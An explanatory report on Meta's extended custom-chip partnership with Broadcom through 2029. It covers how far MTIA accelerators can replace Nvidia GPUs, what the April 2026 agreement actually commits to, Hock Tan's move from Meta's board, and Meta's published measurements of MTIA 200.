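# Meta's Broadcom chip deal through 2029: how far it reduces reliance on Nvidia, and how the market reacted

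## Why do companies that buy Nvidia chips also design their own?

Meta Platforms, the owner of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, is one of the largest buyers of Nvidia's AI chips. It also develops its own chips, the Meta Training and Inference Accelerator (MTIA) family, with the US chip company Broadcom. On 14 April 2026, Meta and Broadcom extended that work through 2029, and Meta committed to a first deployment of more than one gigawatt. Google and Amazon also develop their own chips, the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU) and Trainium respectively, and still buy from Nvidia.

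The companies that design alternatives to Nvidia's chips are also its biggest customers. Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, Google and Oracle accounted for around half of Nvidia's flagship AI chip revenue from 2023 to 2025, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing.

### GPUs and custom accelerators

An accelerator is a chip designed for the heavy arithmetic of AI models, which is mostly multiplying large grids of numbers. It carries out thousands of similar operations at once, while an ordinary processor works through varied instructions a few at a time.

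The best-known kind of AI chip is the graphics processing unit, or GPU. Nvidia once sold GPUs mainly to the video game industry (Koh, 2026, *Why is Nvidia king of the AI chip hill*). Drawing a game scene means repeating one small calculation for millions of pixels, and neural networks need similarly repetitive arithmetic. Nvidia and its rival AMD sell the same GPUs to many customers, so a GPU has to run AI models that its designers have never seen.

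A custom accelerator is designed for one company's own workloads. Engineers call it an application-specific integrated circuit (ASIC), and Broadcom calls it an XPU. Such chips are smaller and cheaper to manufacture than GPUs because they handle a narrower range of tasks, according to SiliconANGLE's *Meta doubles down on partnership with Broadcom on custom AI processors* (2026). Every circuit on a chip takes up area and power, even if the workload never uses it. A designer who knows the workload can leave out unused circuits and use the space for other things, such as more memory. Specialized chips can still be fast. Google's TPUv7, for example, can perform about 2.3 times as many operations per second as Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024.

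Custom chips can be cheaper and more efficient on a fixed set of tasks, according to TechSpot, but they are less flexible than GPUs. A new chip commonly takes two years or more to get from specification to data center. If the design of AI models changes in the meantime, the company owns hardware suited to the old ones, whereas a GPU owner can adapt by rewriting some software. Meta carries more of this risk than Google or Amazon, which rent their accelerators to outside customers through their cloud services. Meta uses its MTIA chips only for its own work, so no outside customer will take up capacity it doesn't need.

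### Training, inference and ranking

Training is the computation that produces a model from data. Meta trained its Llama language models on Nvidia GPUs. A large training run is a single job that occupies thousands of chips for weeks. The chips must constantly exchange results, so the links between them matter about as much as the chips themselves.

Inference is the computation a trained model performs to answer a request, such as a WhatsApp user's question to Meta AI, the company's chatbot. The work arrives as an enormous number of short jobs, and the operator cares about the delay and cost of each one. A language model must reread its stored parameters from memory for every few characters it writes, so memory speed often limits how fast it can answer.

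Ranking and recommendation models choose which posts and advertisements a user sees. Like other models, they go through training and inference, but they place different demands on the hardware. Much of their work is looking up entries in huge tables that describe users and posts, with fairly little arithmetic on each entry. In April 2026, the Reuters journalist Babu reported in *Meta extends custom chips deal with Broadcom to power AI ambitions* that Meta's own MTIA 300 chip already runs its ranking and recommendation systems. Three more chips were due through 2027, and Meta intends the later generations for inference.

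### From specification to rack

The company that will use a custom chip first writes a specification that sets out which models the chip must run, how fast it must run them, how much memory and electricity it can use, and when it must be ready. Meta writes the specification for MTIA. Engineers then turn the specification into a logical design, which describes the circuits in code, and turn that into a physical layout of billions of transistors. Meta shares this design work with Broadcom, which contributes chip design, packaging and networking technology.

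Neither company has a factory that can make these processors. They rely on a foundry, a company that manufactures chips to other firms' designs. For advanced chips, this is usually TSMC of Taiwan, which made the first MTIA chips. Broadcom says the new MTIA chips will be the first AI chips made on a two-nanometer process. "Two-nanometer" names a manufacturing generation, not the size of any part. Each new generation fits more transistors into the same area and uses less energy per operation.

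The bare processor then needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside it. HBM is a stack of memory chips that can feed data to the processor quickly, and SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all of the world's supply. The foundry or a specialist firm joins the processor and memory into one unit, a step called advanced packaging. Contract manufacturers mount the finished units on boards and build the boards into racks with power supplies, cooling and network switches. Meta installs the racks in its data centers, and Broadcom's Ethernet equipment links them into clusters.

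A company that buys Nvidia chips avoids nearly all of the design and software work, because Nvidia has already done it and spreads the cost over many customers. A company that develops its own chip bears that cost alone and pays most of it before the first chip is made. If design and software cost $1 billion, they add $10,000 to the cost of each chip when the company makes 100,000, but only $1,000 when it makes a million. Custom accelerators therefore make sense only for very large users, and there are few of those. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025.

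### What a gigawatt measures

Companies state the size of these deployments by the total electrical power the hardware needs, measured in gigawatts. One gigawatt would supply roughly 750,000 US homes. Power is a useful measure for multi-year contracts because they cover chips that do not exist yet, so the number of chips is unknown. A data center's power supply is known early and limits how much hardware it can hold.

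A gigawatt is a loose measure of computing, though. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a data center draws roughly twice the rated power of its AI chips because servers, networks and the building also need electricity. A one-gigawatt data center thus has about 500 megawatts for the chips. Epoch AI also lists the rated power and speed of each major chip. Dividing the 500 megawatts by each chip's rated power gives the following approximate totals.

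| Chip | Rated power | Chips in a 1 GW data center | Same computing power in H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 400 W | 1,250,000 | 390,000 |
| Nvidia H100 | 700 W | 710,000 | 710,000 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 500 W | 1,000,000 | 670,000 |
| Google TPU v5e | 225 W | 2,200,000 | 440,000 |
| Google TPU v6e | 380 W | 1,300,000 | 1,200,000 |

One gigawatt can power 700,000 chips or more than two million, depending on the chip, and the total computing power varies threefold. The calculation is consistent with at least one real site, Amazon's data center at New Carlisle, Indiana, which runs on Trainium chips. Epoch AI estimates that it has about 1.1 gigawatts of capacity and the computing power of roughly 700,000 H100s. The last column uses peak speeds from specification sheets, and chips in daily use fall short of those by differing amounts. Epoch does not track Meta's chips, so its data cannot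 be used to estimate how many MTIA chips Meta's gigawatt would power.

It is also unclear what a company includes in a gigawatt. If it counts only the rated power of the chips and not the rest of the building, each gigawatt holds twice as much hardware as the table shows. The figure also doesn't specify when the chips will be running. They can wait for installation after delivery, and a one-gigawatt commitment might mean machines running next year or a total the buyer reaches only near the end of the contract.

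### Reasons to rely less on Nvidia

Price is the reason best supported by figures. Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion and a gross margin of 74.8% for the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, meaning that about $25 of every $100 customers paid covered the direct cost of production. Revenue had doubled from a year earlier, while the margin had risen from 73.4%.

A company that designs its own chip cannot keep all of the other $75. Nvidia pays for research and software out of that money, and a custom chip also needs research and software, plus a profit for Broadcom. But Nvidia's margin is large enough to leave room for a cheaper alternative. The margin may narrow slightly, since Nvidia forecast 71–72% for the following quarter, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of the company's regulatory filing. Shilov (2026) reported in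 *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* that rising costs have also led Nvidia to revise its pricing strategy for the fiscal year that begins in early 2027. A customer with no alternative to Nvidia has little influence over such a revision.

Besides being expensive, GPUs are hard to get, according to both SiliconANGLE and TechSpot. Nvidia's chips made up over 60% of the world's AI computing power in Epoch AI's January 2026 estimates, and Google's and Amazon's chips made up much of the rest. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia’s rivals, from AMD to Google* (2026) still gave the figure as about three-fifths in November. Epoch's percentage covers chips that companies have acquired since 2022, not just the latest quarter's sales, and excludes MTIA. Nvidia and its challengers need many of the same factories and the same memory, which weakens scarcity as an argument for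 custom chips. To reserve supply, Nvidia increased its commitments to suppliers from $279 billion to $390 billion in a single quarter.

Companies also design their own chips to control the roadmap, the schedule of future chips and their features. Nvidia decides how much memory its next GPU has and when it ships. It increasingly decides what surrounds the GPU too, because it now sells complete racks such as the Vera Rubin NVL72. *Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion* (Blackwood, 2026) points out that buyers of such systems have to weigh networking, rack power and cooling as well as chip speed. Customers therefore plan their buildings around Nvidia's decisions. Nvidia's leadership has also changed. The November results were its first since its founder, Jensen Huang, stepped down as chief executive, according to *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth*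 (Xinhua, 2026). Colette Kress, the interim chief executive, said the roadmap was on track. She may well be right, but a company that depends on one supplier has to take such assurances on trust.

The remaining reason is that a company can design a chip to fit its own work. Meta ranks posts and advertisements for billions of people every day, and it knows in detail what a chip needs to do for that work. A GPU has capabilities that the work never uses. Google's experience suggests how far a company can take its own designs: it held more AI computing power than anyone else at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI attributes to its TPUs. Even so, in mid-2026 Nvidia's dominance was spreading from training deeper into inference, the work that custom chips are supposed to suit best, according to *Nvidia reportedly tightens grip on AI inference market despite growing competition* (Chen, 2026).

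### Hedging and replacing

A hedge is a commitment that limits a company's losses if another supplier's products become expensive, scarce or unavailable. It can be worth having even when it costs more than having no hedge.

A hypothetical company needs 100 units of computing a year. Supplier A charges $10 million a unit, so buying everything from A costs $1,000 million. Buying 80 units from A and 20 from supplier B, which charges $11 million a unit, costs $1,020 million, so in an ordinary year the company spends an extra $20 million with no benefit. If A raises its price by half, to $15 million, buying everything from A costs $1,500 million, while splitting the order costs $1,420 million and saves $80 million. On cost alone, splitting the order is worthwhile if the chance of such a price rise is more than one in five, the point at which the expected saving equals the expected extra cost.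 Splitting the order also helps in a shortage. If A can deliver only half of each order, a company that buys only from A gets 50 units, while one that uses both suppliers gets 60.

Sixty is still far short of 100, so this hedge only reduces the damage, and only if two conditions hold. First, B's chips must be able to do work that A's would otherwise have done. If the company is short of chips for training and B's can only rank posts, they help only by freeing some of A's chips from ranking. Second, B must not fail at the same time as A, as it might if both depend on the same foundry.

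Replacing A would be a much bigger step, because the company would buy all 100 units from B and depend on B instead. A hedge keeps A as a supplier, and A's sales may even grow. If the company's needs double to 200 units and B supplies 60, A's share drops from 100% to 70%, but its sales rise from 100 units to 140. Meta's 2026 orders look like hedging. Before it extended the Broadcom agreement, it had committed to millions of chips from Nvidia and six gigawatts of GPUs from AMD.

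## What did Meta and Broadcom agree?

In early 2026, some observers doubted that MTIA had much of a future because Meta had placed large orders with Nvidia and AMD. Meta and Broadcom responded in April with one firm commitment and several plans.

### The doubts of early 2026

Meta announced a large purchase from Nvidia on 17 February 2026. SiliconANGLE (2026) wrote that day that the deal's implications for Meta's own chips were perhaps its most telling part. Meta had deployed its first MTIA chip in 2023 and updated it in 2024. In November 2025 The Information, a US technology news site, had reported that Meta was also considering Google's TPUs. It was reasonable to ask how much work would be left for Meta's own chips.

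A more specific reason for doubt emerged by the end of February, when The Information reported that Meta had run into problems designing its chips. According to a summary of the report in *Meta scraps advanced AI training chip after design roadblocks* (Çıtak, 2026), Meta had abandoned its most advanced training chip and was moving to a simpler version.

The abandoned chip was code-named Olympus. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, traces its failure to Meta's purchase of Rivos, a chip startup. Rivos had a processor core that could be programmed much like an Nvidia GPU. Programmers write instructions for one small task, and the hardware runs many copies of it at once. On MTIA, each instruction works on a whole block of data, and someone has to arrange the data to suit. Meta planned to build Olympus around the Rivos core, then cancelled it because the system and packaging design was too ambitious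 and the software was far from ready. Meanwhile, managers of Meta's existing chip teams had divided the Rivos engineers among themselves.

Some coverage treated the cancellation as a step back toward outside suppliers. Chen wrote in *Meta reportedly scraps advanced in-house AI chip* that the setbacks were forcing Meta to rely more heavily on them, and the headline named Nvidia and AMD. The reports were also awkward for Broadcom, because investors were already asking how much it gained from Meta's chip plans, and a smaller MTIA program would mean fewer chips to sell.

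Hock Tan, Broadcom's chief executive, replied on the company's March earnings call that, "contrary to recent analyst reports," the MTIA roadmap was "alive and well", according to TechSpot. He did not name the analysts, but said Broadcom was already shipping MTIA chips and that the next generation would reach multiple gigawatts in 2027 and beyond.

Tan's reply and the report about Olympus can both be true. He was defending the MTIA line, and Meta could cancel an ambitious training chip and keep developing chips for inference and recommendation. Meta announced roughly this soon after the call. Molla reported in *Meta doubles down on custom inference chips after reportedly scrapping training chip* that the company would develop four new MTIA generations. So Tan had good grounds for saying that MTIA would continue, but he had not shown that Meta could build a replacement for the GPUs it uses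 for training.

### The wording of the April announcement

Meta and Broadcom published differing announcements on 14 April. Meta's post gives no end date for the partnership and does not mention a manufacturing process. Broadcom's release gives the year 2029, but describes it in terms of "plans". Reuters left out that qualification and reported an extension until 2029.

The main clauses sort as follows.

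| Clause | Kind | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A commitment "that exceeds 1GW" | Firm commitment | It is the only quantity that the companies called a commitment |
| A "sustained, multi-gigawatt rollout" after that | Plan | It has no total and no dates |
| Partnership through 2029 | Plan | The companies attached no purchases to the later years |
| Joint development of "multiple generations" of MTIA | Plan | The companies did not say how many generations |
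| Broadcom's help with chip design, packaging and networking | Description | It sets out how the companies divide the work |
| Greater "performance and efficiency" for Meta | Description | Meta gave no figure and no chip for comparison |
| First AI accelerator on a two-nanometer process | Description | It is Broadcom's claim about a future product |

Even the firm commitment leaves unclear who owes what. Meta's post says the agreement "includes" the commitment, which could mean Meta must buy the chips, Broadcom must supply them, or both. Bloomberg Law's *Meta, Broadcom Deepen Ties on Chips; Tan Departs Meta Board* (2026) describes a commitment to develop chips that will provide the gigawatt. A promise to develop chips would be much weaker than a promise to pay for them. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, spoke of rolling out more than one gigawatt "to start", which suggests that Meta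 at least intended to install the hardware.

Meta also warned readers not to rely on its forward-looking statements as predictions. Such warnings are routine, but this one applies to most of what made the deal look large. Without the plans, the April agreement is for slightly more than one gigawatt and has no delivery date.

### What the companies did not publish

The companies did not publish a price. Bloomberg Law called the partnership "multibillion-dollar" and cited an unnamed person familiar with the rollout for its expected value.

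Meta's first gigawatt would cost $10–20 billion if a range discussed on Broadcom's June earnings call applies to it. According to MarketBeat's *Broadcom Q2 2026 Earnings Call Transcript*, the analyst Ben Reitzes recalled that Tan had earlier estimated the market at "10 to 20" per gigawatt, presumably in billions of dollars. Tan replied that the dollar amount per gigawatt was relatively stable. Broadcom's financing partners also arranged $35 billion for a one-gigawatt deployment by the AI company Anthropic, though that sum may cover more than Broadcom's own products. Meta may well have negotiated different terms, so these figures indicate only the order of magnitude.

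The companies have not published the number of chips either. Tom's Hardware's *Broadcom to supply Meta with custom silicon through 2029* mentions hundreds of thousands of processors but calls the companies "tight-lipped" about exact volumes. That figure is plausible for the first gigawatt. If half the power reaches the accelerators and each draws one to two kilowatts, a gigawatt supports 250,000 to 500,000 of them.

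The companies also did not publish any penalties. Some supply contracts require the customer to pay even if it no longer wants the goods, while others let it cancel or postpone for a fee. Meta's commitment could be either kind. The difference would matter a great deal if a chip arrived late or was slower than Meta expected, because Meta might then want to spend the money on GPUs.

The companies also left open whether Broadcom would be Meta's only design partner, and it probably isn't. *Meta, MediaTek, TSMC push AI chips to challenge Google* (Liu, 2026) cites anonymous chip industry sources who expect Qualcomm and Broadcom to remain key partners. The sources also describe the Taiwanese chip designer MediaTek as a clear partner and say that Arm, which licenses processor designs, is involved. They do not say which company works on which chip. If they are right, Meta can give some future work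 to other designers, and Broadcom's plans through 2029 depend partly on continuing to win Meta's work.

### Three gigawatts and the first order

On Broadcom's June call, Tan said the company expected to deploy three gigawatts for Meta under the April agreement through the end of 2028. He said Broadcom had received the initial order, for one gigawatt, and would start delivering it in the second half of 2027. The order covers accelerators and Broadcom's networking equipment.

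The order makes the April commitment much more concrete because Meta had moved from an announcement to a purchase, but it covers only a third of the three gigawatts. Tan used the word "expect" for the other two. On the same call, he described 1.3 gigawatts for OpenAI in 2027 as a "contractual commitment", a stronger term than he used for Meta's total. He gave no figure for 2029, the last year of the partnership.

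In September, Tan repeated the three-gigawatt figure. He said Broadcom would deliver three generations of MTIA accelerators by the end of 2027 and had "line of sight" to three gigawatts across them through 2028, according to StatementDog's *博通 (AVGO) 2026 Q3 法說會逐字稿*, a transcript of the call in English and Chinese. Executives use "line of sight" for sales they can foresee but have not necessarily booked. Tan did not announce a second order from Meta on the call.

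Since Meta has to install the chips after delivery, those that arrive late in 2027 might do little work until 2028.

### Which chips ship when

On the September call, Tan also said that Broadcom expected "production shipments" of an MTIA accelerator in its fiscal fourth quarter. Its third quarter ended on 2 August (Broadcom, 2026), so the fourth ran from early August to about the start of November 2026. In June, Tan had said that deliveries of the first gigawatt would begin in the second half of 2027, well after that quarter. In March, he had said that Broadcom was already shipping MTIA chips.

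These statements most likely concern different chips. Meta has several MTIA generations under way, and the June date applied to a particular order. Tan described the partnership as "on track" in September and did not say that Broadcom had brought the order forward.

The chips Broadcom was shipping in March may have been the MTIA 300, which Meta was already using by April, but Tan did not name them.

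The production shipments of autumn 2026 may be of a chip code-named Iris. In *Meta to put AI chip into production in September*, Paul, Cherney and Nellis reported in July on an internal memo saying that Meta planned to start manufacturing Iris in September, after six weeks of testing found no major problems. The journalists called this a positive sign for an effort that had "floundered" since its launch more than half a decade earlier. Iris is one of four chips that Meta unveiled in March, and Meta plans to launch a new chip about every six months through 2027.

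The dates do not quite match. An advanced chip usually spends three months or more at the foundry, so a chip that TSMC started in September would be unlikely to ship by the start of November. TSMC may have started some chips earlier, or the manufacturing start given in the memo may refer to a later stage. Broadcom may also have meant a different chip. Tan described it only as optimized for inference and recommendation, which could apply to more than one MTIA generation.

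The companies also have not disclosed which chips are in the first one-gigawatt order. Deliveries are due to begin in the second half of 2027, which suggests a later generation. The order could be for Arke, Astrid or both. The News International's *Meta to deploy custom Arke and Astrid AI chips in 2027* (2026) reports that Meta was testing Arke, the third generation, in September.

This uncertainty affects what the three gigawatts include. In June, Tan tied the total to the April agreement, whose first order starts in the second half of 2027. In September, he tied it to three chip generations that Broadcom would deliver between then and the end of 2027. If the first of those is the chip due in autumn 2026, the total includes hardware outside the one-gigawatt order. Adding the autumn shipments to the three gigawatts may therefore count them twice.

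### The two-nanometer claim

Broadcom's release also calls the new MTIA chip the first two-nanometer AI compute accelerator. TechSpot described the chips as the first AI chips made on a two-nanometer process, while The Next Web's *Meta and Broadcom extend their AI chip deal to 2029* (2026) and SiliconANGLE limited the claim to custom AI chips. The difference matters because AMD also has a two-nanometer chip.

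AMD said in January 2026 that its Instinct MI455X, a GPU for AI data centers, would combine two-nanometer and three-nanometer silicon, and that it planned to ship systems with the chip in the second half of 2026. Broadcom's first gigawatt for Meta starts to arrive a year later. If that order includes the two-nanometer MTIA chip and AMD kept to its schedule, AMD's chip shipped before Meta's.

Broadcom could still be right if the chip it expected to ship in autumn 2026 uses the two-nanometer process, but it has not said that it does. Broadcom might also mean that it was first to complete a design or produce a working sample. The release gives no date for either, so outsiders can't check the claim.

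The narrower claim, about custom chips, is easier to defend because AMD sells the MI455X to many customers. The line between custom and general-purpose chips is not entirely clear, though, since AMD has said that the first GPUs in Meta's six-gigawatt order will be from the same generation but customized for Meta's workloads. It is still reasonable to put them in a separate category from MTIA, because AMD designs the GPUs and MTIA is Meta's own design.

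Being first would matter little to Meta, which gets the benefits of the newer process whether or not AMD adopted it earlier.

### Tan's move from Meta's board

Meta announced in February 2024 that Tan would join its board of directors (Meta, 2024), so he was helping to oversee Meta while running one of its suppliers. On 8 April 2026, six days before the companies announced their agreement, he told Meta that he would not stand for re-election, according to a regulatory filing (Meta, 2026). He left at the annual meeting on 27 May, according to Quartr's *Meta Platforms (META) AGM 2026 summary* (2026).

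Meta attributed Tan's departure to the "scale" of the expanded partnership. Tom's Hardware suggested that he was leaving to avoid a conflict of interest, a phrase Meta did not use. As a director of Meta, Tan should want it to buy the best chips at the lowest price, whoever designs them, but as Broadcom's chief executive he should want Meta to buy more from Broadcom at a good margin.

Meta's *Definitive Proxy Statement* (2026) reports that the company already paid Broadcom about $2.3 billion in 2025 for components, bought both directly and indirectly, and for services such as design, development and engineering. Meta did not break down the total, so it is unclear how much was spent on MTIA. Some of it may have paid for networking equipment that Meta would have needed with any accelerator.

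Meta's board considered these payments and decided that they did not interfere with Tan's independent judgment. Tan also sat with Nancy Killefer and Tracey Travis on the audit and privacy committee, which reviews Meta's dealings with companies connected to its directors. Under Meta's policy, he had to step aside from any review of a Broadcom deal, or a different committee had to handle it. Meta did not describe how it had reviewed the April agreement, which the companies announced while Tan was still a director.

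The size of the new orders may have made it harder for Tan to stay on Meta's board. Under Nasdaq's rules, a director generally does not count as independent if he is an executive of a supplier that gets more than 5% of its revenue from the company. Meta's $2.3 billion was roughly 3.6% of Broadcom's fiscal 2025 revenue of about $64 billion. A gigawatt of hardware at $10–20 billion could take Meta past 5% if Broadcom delivered most of it in one year, even though Broadcom's revenue is growing fast. Neither company has given this as the reason for Tan's departure, but it fits Meta's remark about scale.

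Tan still has a conflict of interest, although he no longer has a vote on Meta's board. Meta said that as an adviser he would give guidance on its custom chip roadmap and help shape its infrastructure investments. He can tell Meta what Broadcom can build and when, which Meta needs to know to plan its chips. But he also has an interest in how much of Meta's budget goes to MTIA, and in whether MediaTek or Qualcomm gets part of the work. Meta's announcement included nothing about his pay or about whether he would withdraw from discussions of Broadcom's competitors.

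The move may also make the relationship harder for outsiders to follow. Meta's policy on related-party deals covers directors, executives, large shareholders and their families, and Tan's advisory role does not put him in any of these groups. Meta will probably still have to report its 2026 payments to Broadcom, because Tan was a director for part of that year. It may no longer publish them after that, around the time the first gigawatt of chips starts to arrive.

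## Which Nvidia work can Meta's chips replace?

Meta's MTIA chips already do a large amount of the ranking and recommendation work that would otherwise run on GPUs. Chips for running language models are due in 2027, while training Meta's largest language models appears to remain on GPUs. Language models come later because Meta designed its early chips for ranking, and the choices that made them cheap for that work also made them slow at generating text.

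### How an MTIA chip works

The main part of an MTIA chip is a grid of identical small processors, which Meta calls processing elements. *Meta's Second Generation AI Chip* (Coburn, Tang and colleagues, 2025) describes MTIA 200, which Meta then called MTIA 2i. The chip has 64 processing elements, arranged eight by eight.

Each element contains two small general-purpose cores and several circuits that each do one kind of job. One circuit multiplies grids of numbers, another adds up the results, and others apply simple functions to long rows of numbers, rearrange data or move it in and out. The cores send commands to these circuits and perform any operation the circuits can't. The circuits work at the same time, so an element can fetch its next block of data while it multiplies the current one.

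MTIA 200 has three levels of memory. Each of its 64 processing elements has 384 kilobytes of its own. All 64 share 256 megabytes of fast on-chip memory, which supplies 2.7 terabytes (TB) a second. Outside the chip are up to 128 gigabytes of LPDDR, a low-power memory also common in phones, which supplies only 0.2 TB a second. Data in the shared on-chip memory arrives about 13 times as fast as data from outside, so a model runs well only if most of the data it needs is on the chip. Nvidia's data center GPUs use HBM as their external memory, but Meta left it out of MTIA 200 to save money and power.

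The links between MTIA 200 chips are also modest. A server holds 24 of the chips and two ordinary processors. The chips exchange data over the server's standard internal connections and reach other servers through its network cards. These links are enough for a model that fits on one or two chips, as many ranking models do.

### Why ranking suits this design

When someone opens Instagram, a recommendation system chooses what to show them in stages. A retrieval model cuts about a million candidate posts or ads to between 10,000 and 100,000. An early-stage ranking model cuts those to a few hundred, and a late-stage model scores those that remain and picks the ones the user sees. Retrieval takes one million to 10 million operations per candidate, while late-stage ranking takes 200 million to two billion.

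The lookup tables for users, posts and ads make up about 90% of such a model's size. To score an ad, the chip looks up the relevant rows and feeds them into a fairly small neural network. The tables are far too big for the chip's fast memory, but LPDDR can hold a lot of data cheaply. Many lookups also repeat. According to Coburn and colleagues, MTIA 200 finds 40–60% of the table entries it needs, and over 95% of the data for the neural network, in its on-chip memory.

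The chip also scores many candidates together. Two of Meta's simpler models use batches of 512 and about 4,000, so the chip uses each number it loads from the neural network in hundreds or thousands of calculations.

A language model doesn't fit this pattern, because the chip has to reread all of the model's parameters for each token (a word or part of a word) it generates. Llama 2 7B, one of Meta's smaller language models, has seven billion parameters. At two bytes each, they take up 14 gigabytes, and MTIA 200 needs about 68 milliseconds to read that much from LPDDR. Meta's limit was 60 milliseconds per token, so the chip would miss it even if the arithmetic took no time. Serving many users at once produces more tokens from each read but does not make the read shorter.

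Coburn and colleagues got the same result in practice. MTIA 200 processed the user's prompt within the 600 milliseconds Meta allowed, but then generated the answer too slowly. It also failed with the slightly larger Llama 3 8B.

### From MTIA 100 to MTIA 500

Meta switched to HBM for its newer chips. The table gives peak speeds for 16-bit arithmetic in trillions of operations per second (TFLOPS).

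| Chip | Main purpose | External memory bandwidth | 16-bit arithmetic | Power | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTIA 100 | Ranking inference, as an experiment | 0.18 TB/s | 51 TFLOPS | 35 W | Succeeded by MTIA 200 |
| MTIA 200 | Ranking inference | 0.20 TB/s | 177 TFLOPS | 85 W | In use |
| MTIA 300 | Training of ranking models | 6.1 TB/s | 600 TFLOPS | 800 W | In use |
| MTIA 400 (Iris) | Ranking and generative AI | 9.2 TB/s | 3,000 TFLOPS | 1,200 W | Manufacturing planned from September 2026, start not established |
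| MTIA 450 (Arke) | Generative AI inference | 18.4 TB/s | 3,500 TFLOPS | 1,400 W | Reportedly in testing in September, mass deployment planned for early 2027 |
| MTIA 500 (Astrid) | Generative AI inference | 27.6 TB/s | 5,000 TFLOPS | 1,700 W | Mass deployment planned for later in 2027 |

The specifications of the first two chips come from Coburn and colleagues, and those of the other four from Tom's Hardware's *Meta reveals four new MTIA chips built for AI inference*. The code names come from Griffin and Ludlow's *Meta preparing to deploy four new homegrown chips to handle AI*.

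Meta's change of aim shows in the ratio of each chip's arithmetic speed to its memory bandwidth. MTIA 200 can do about 860 operations in the time it takes to load one byte from external memory. That ratio is sensible only because so much of the data that ranking models need is already on the chip. The figure is about 100 for MTIA 300. It rises to about 330 for MTIA 400, which has five times the arithmetic speed of MTIA 300, and falls to about 180 for MTIA 500. Meta gave MTIA 500 three times the memory bandwidth of MTIA 400 because it regards bandwidth as the main limit on generative AI inference, according to Meta's *Four MTIA Chips in Two Years* (2026). At that bandwidth, MTIA 500 could read the weights of Llama 2 7B from memory in about half a millisecond.

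Meta builds these chips from chiplets, separate pieces of silicon that it can replace one at a time. MTIA 300 has one computing chiplet and two networking chiplets. MTIA 400 has two computing chiplets, and MTIA 500 has four smaller ones. MTIA 400, 450 and 500 all fit the same racks, so Meta can install a new generation without redesigning the equipment around it. Meta hopes the chiplets and shared racks will help it keep to its six-month schedule.

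In March 2026, Meta said MTIA 400's performance was competitive with the leading commercial products of the time, and that MTIA 450 had much higher bandwidth than those products. By the time MTIA 450 reaches data centers in volume, it will compete with Nvidia's Vera Rubin generation.

The newer chips also use much more power, with MTIA 500 drawing 20 times as much as MTIA 200. If half of a data center's power reaches the accelerators, one gigawatt can run almost six million MTIA 200s, but only about 360,000 MTIA 450s or 290,000 MTIA 500s. Counts of MTIA chips from different years are therefore hard to compare.

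It is not clear whether manufacturing of Iris began in September 2026 as planned. Broadcom's shipment forecast and the memo that Paul and colleagues reported make an autumn start likely, but neither confirms it.

In September, The News International described Arke as a training chip and said Meta expected to finish work on Astrid in October. Meta, however, describes Arke as an inference chip that can also do other work. Meta's description fits the design better, because the company doubled the chip's memory bandwidth but raised its 16-bit arithmetic speed by only a sixth.

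### What Meta measured on MTIA 200

The best evidence that MTIA can replace GPUs covers only MTIA 200. Coburn and colleagues at Meta presented it in 2025 at ISCA, a leading peer-reviewed computer architecture conference.

Meta ran the same trained models on MTIA 200 and on GPUs in the same data center regions, split live user traffic between the two, and compared advertising revenue, accuracy, delay and error rates. The models performed about equally well on both kinds of chip. For the models Meta had launched on MTIA 200, total cost of ownership was on average 44% lower than on GPUs.

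The paper also has results for nine production models, which needed between 15 million and one billion operations per candidate. For the same total cost, MTIA 200 did between 1.33 and 2.1 times as much work as the GPUs. For the same electricity, it did between 0.8 and 1.21 times as much, with an average of almost exactly one, so its savings must have come mostly from cheaper hardware.

The simple average saving across the nine models is about 39%. The published 44% may include other models or give more weight to the ones Meta uses most.

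There are three reasons to be careful with the 44% figure. First, Coburn and colleagues did not name the GPU. Their record of work on one important model covers roughly the first half of 2024, so the GPUs were probably at least two generations older than the Vera Rubin systems Nvidia was selling in late 2026. Second, Meta chose which models to move and left those that did not suit the chip on GPUs, so the average is for favorable cases. Third, part of the saving came from avoiding HBM, which MTIA 300 and all its successors use, so the figure should not be applied to those chips.

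The savings also took a lot of work. One of Meta's five most important recommendation models at first did half as much work per dollar on MTIA 200 as on GPUs. After eight months of changes, it did 1.8 times as much. Engineers combined operations so that more data stayed on the chip, and changed the order in which jobs ran. The model's developers also wanted a change that would have tripled some of its inputs, but the data would no longer have fitted in on-chip memory and throughput would have dropped by 90%. The engineers rejected the change and found another that improved the model by a similar amount. Meta therefore sometimes had to fit the model to the chip, which limits what its researchers can try.

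Before production, Meta did not know how often the chip's LPDDR memory, which has no built-in error correction, would fail at scale. In a sample of 1,700 servers, 24% had memory errors. Meta considered protecting only the most sensitive data, or tolerating the errors because a ranking is only a prediction anyway, but decided the risk to revenue was too high. It instead turned on a slower form of error correction, which reduced throughput by 10–15%. The published results already include this loss.

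Meta also found a deadlock. Under heavy load, a control processor on the chip waited for data from the server's memory, but the data was stuck behind other traffic that was waiting for the control processor. About 1% of servers lost contact with a chip in stress tests, as did about 0.1% of the servers running certain models in production. Meta fixed this with a firmware update that moved the data onto the chip. It released 23 firmware updates for the chip in 2024, compared with the one or two a year it could install on its GPUs. Owning the design lets Meta repair faults quickly, though an established product might have had fewer of them.

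The chip can work twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, but Meta kept most recommendation models at 16 bits because converting them took effort and often gained only a few percent. Skipping zeros in a model could also have doubled the speed, but it made many models less accurate.

Coburn and colleagues are inconsistent about how complex a model MTIA 200 can run. They describe two billion operations per candidate as unattainable in one place, but elsewhere expect the chip to manage at least that many. Either way, a GPU with high-bandwidth memory can handle more, and Coburn and colleagues call MTIA 200 unsuitable for large language models.

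### Training ranking models on MTIA 300

MTIA 300 is the first MTIA chip that Meta designed for training, and it trains ranking and recommendation models. These models' lookup tables can contain over 99% of their parameters, according to Krishnamurthy and Bland's *MTIA 300* (2026). The tables are too large for one chip, so each chip in a cluster holds part of them.

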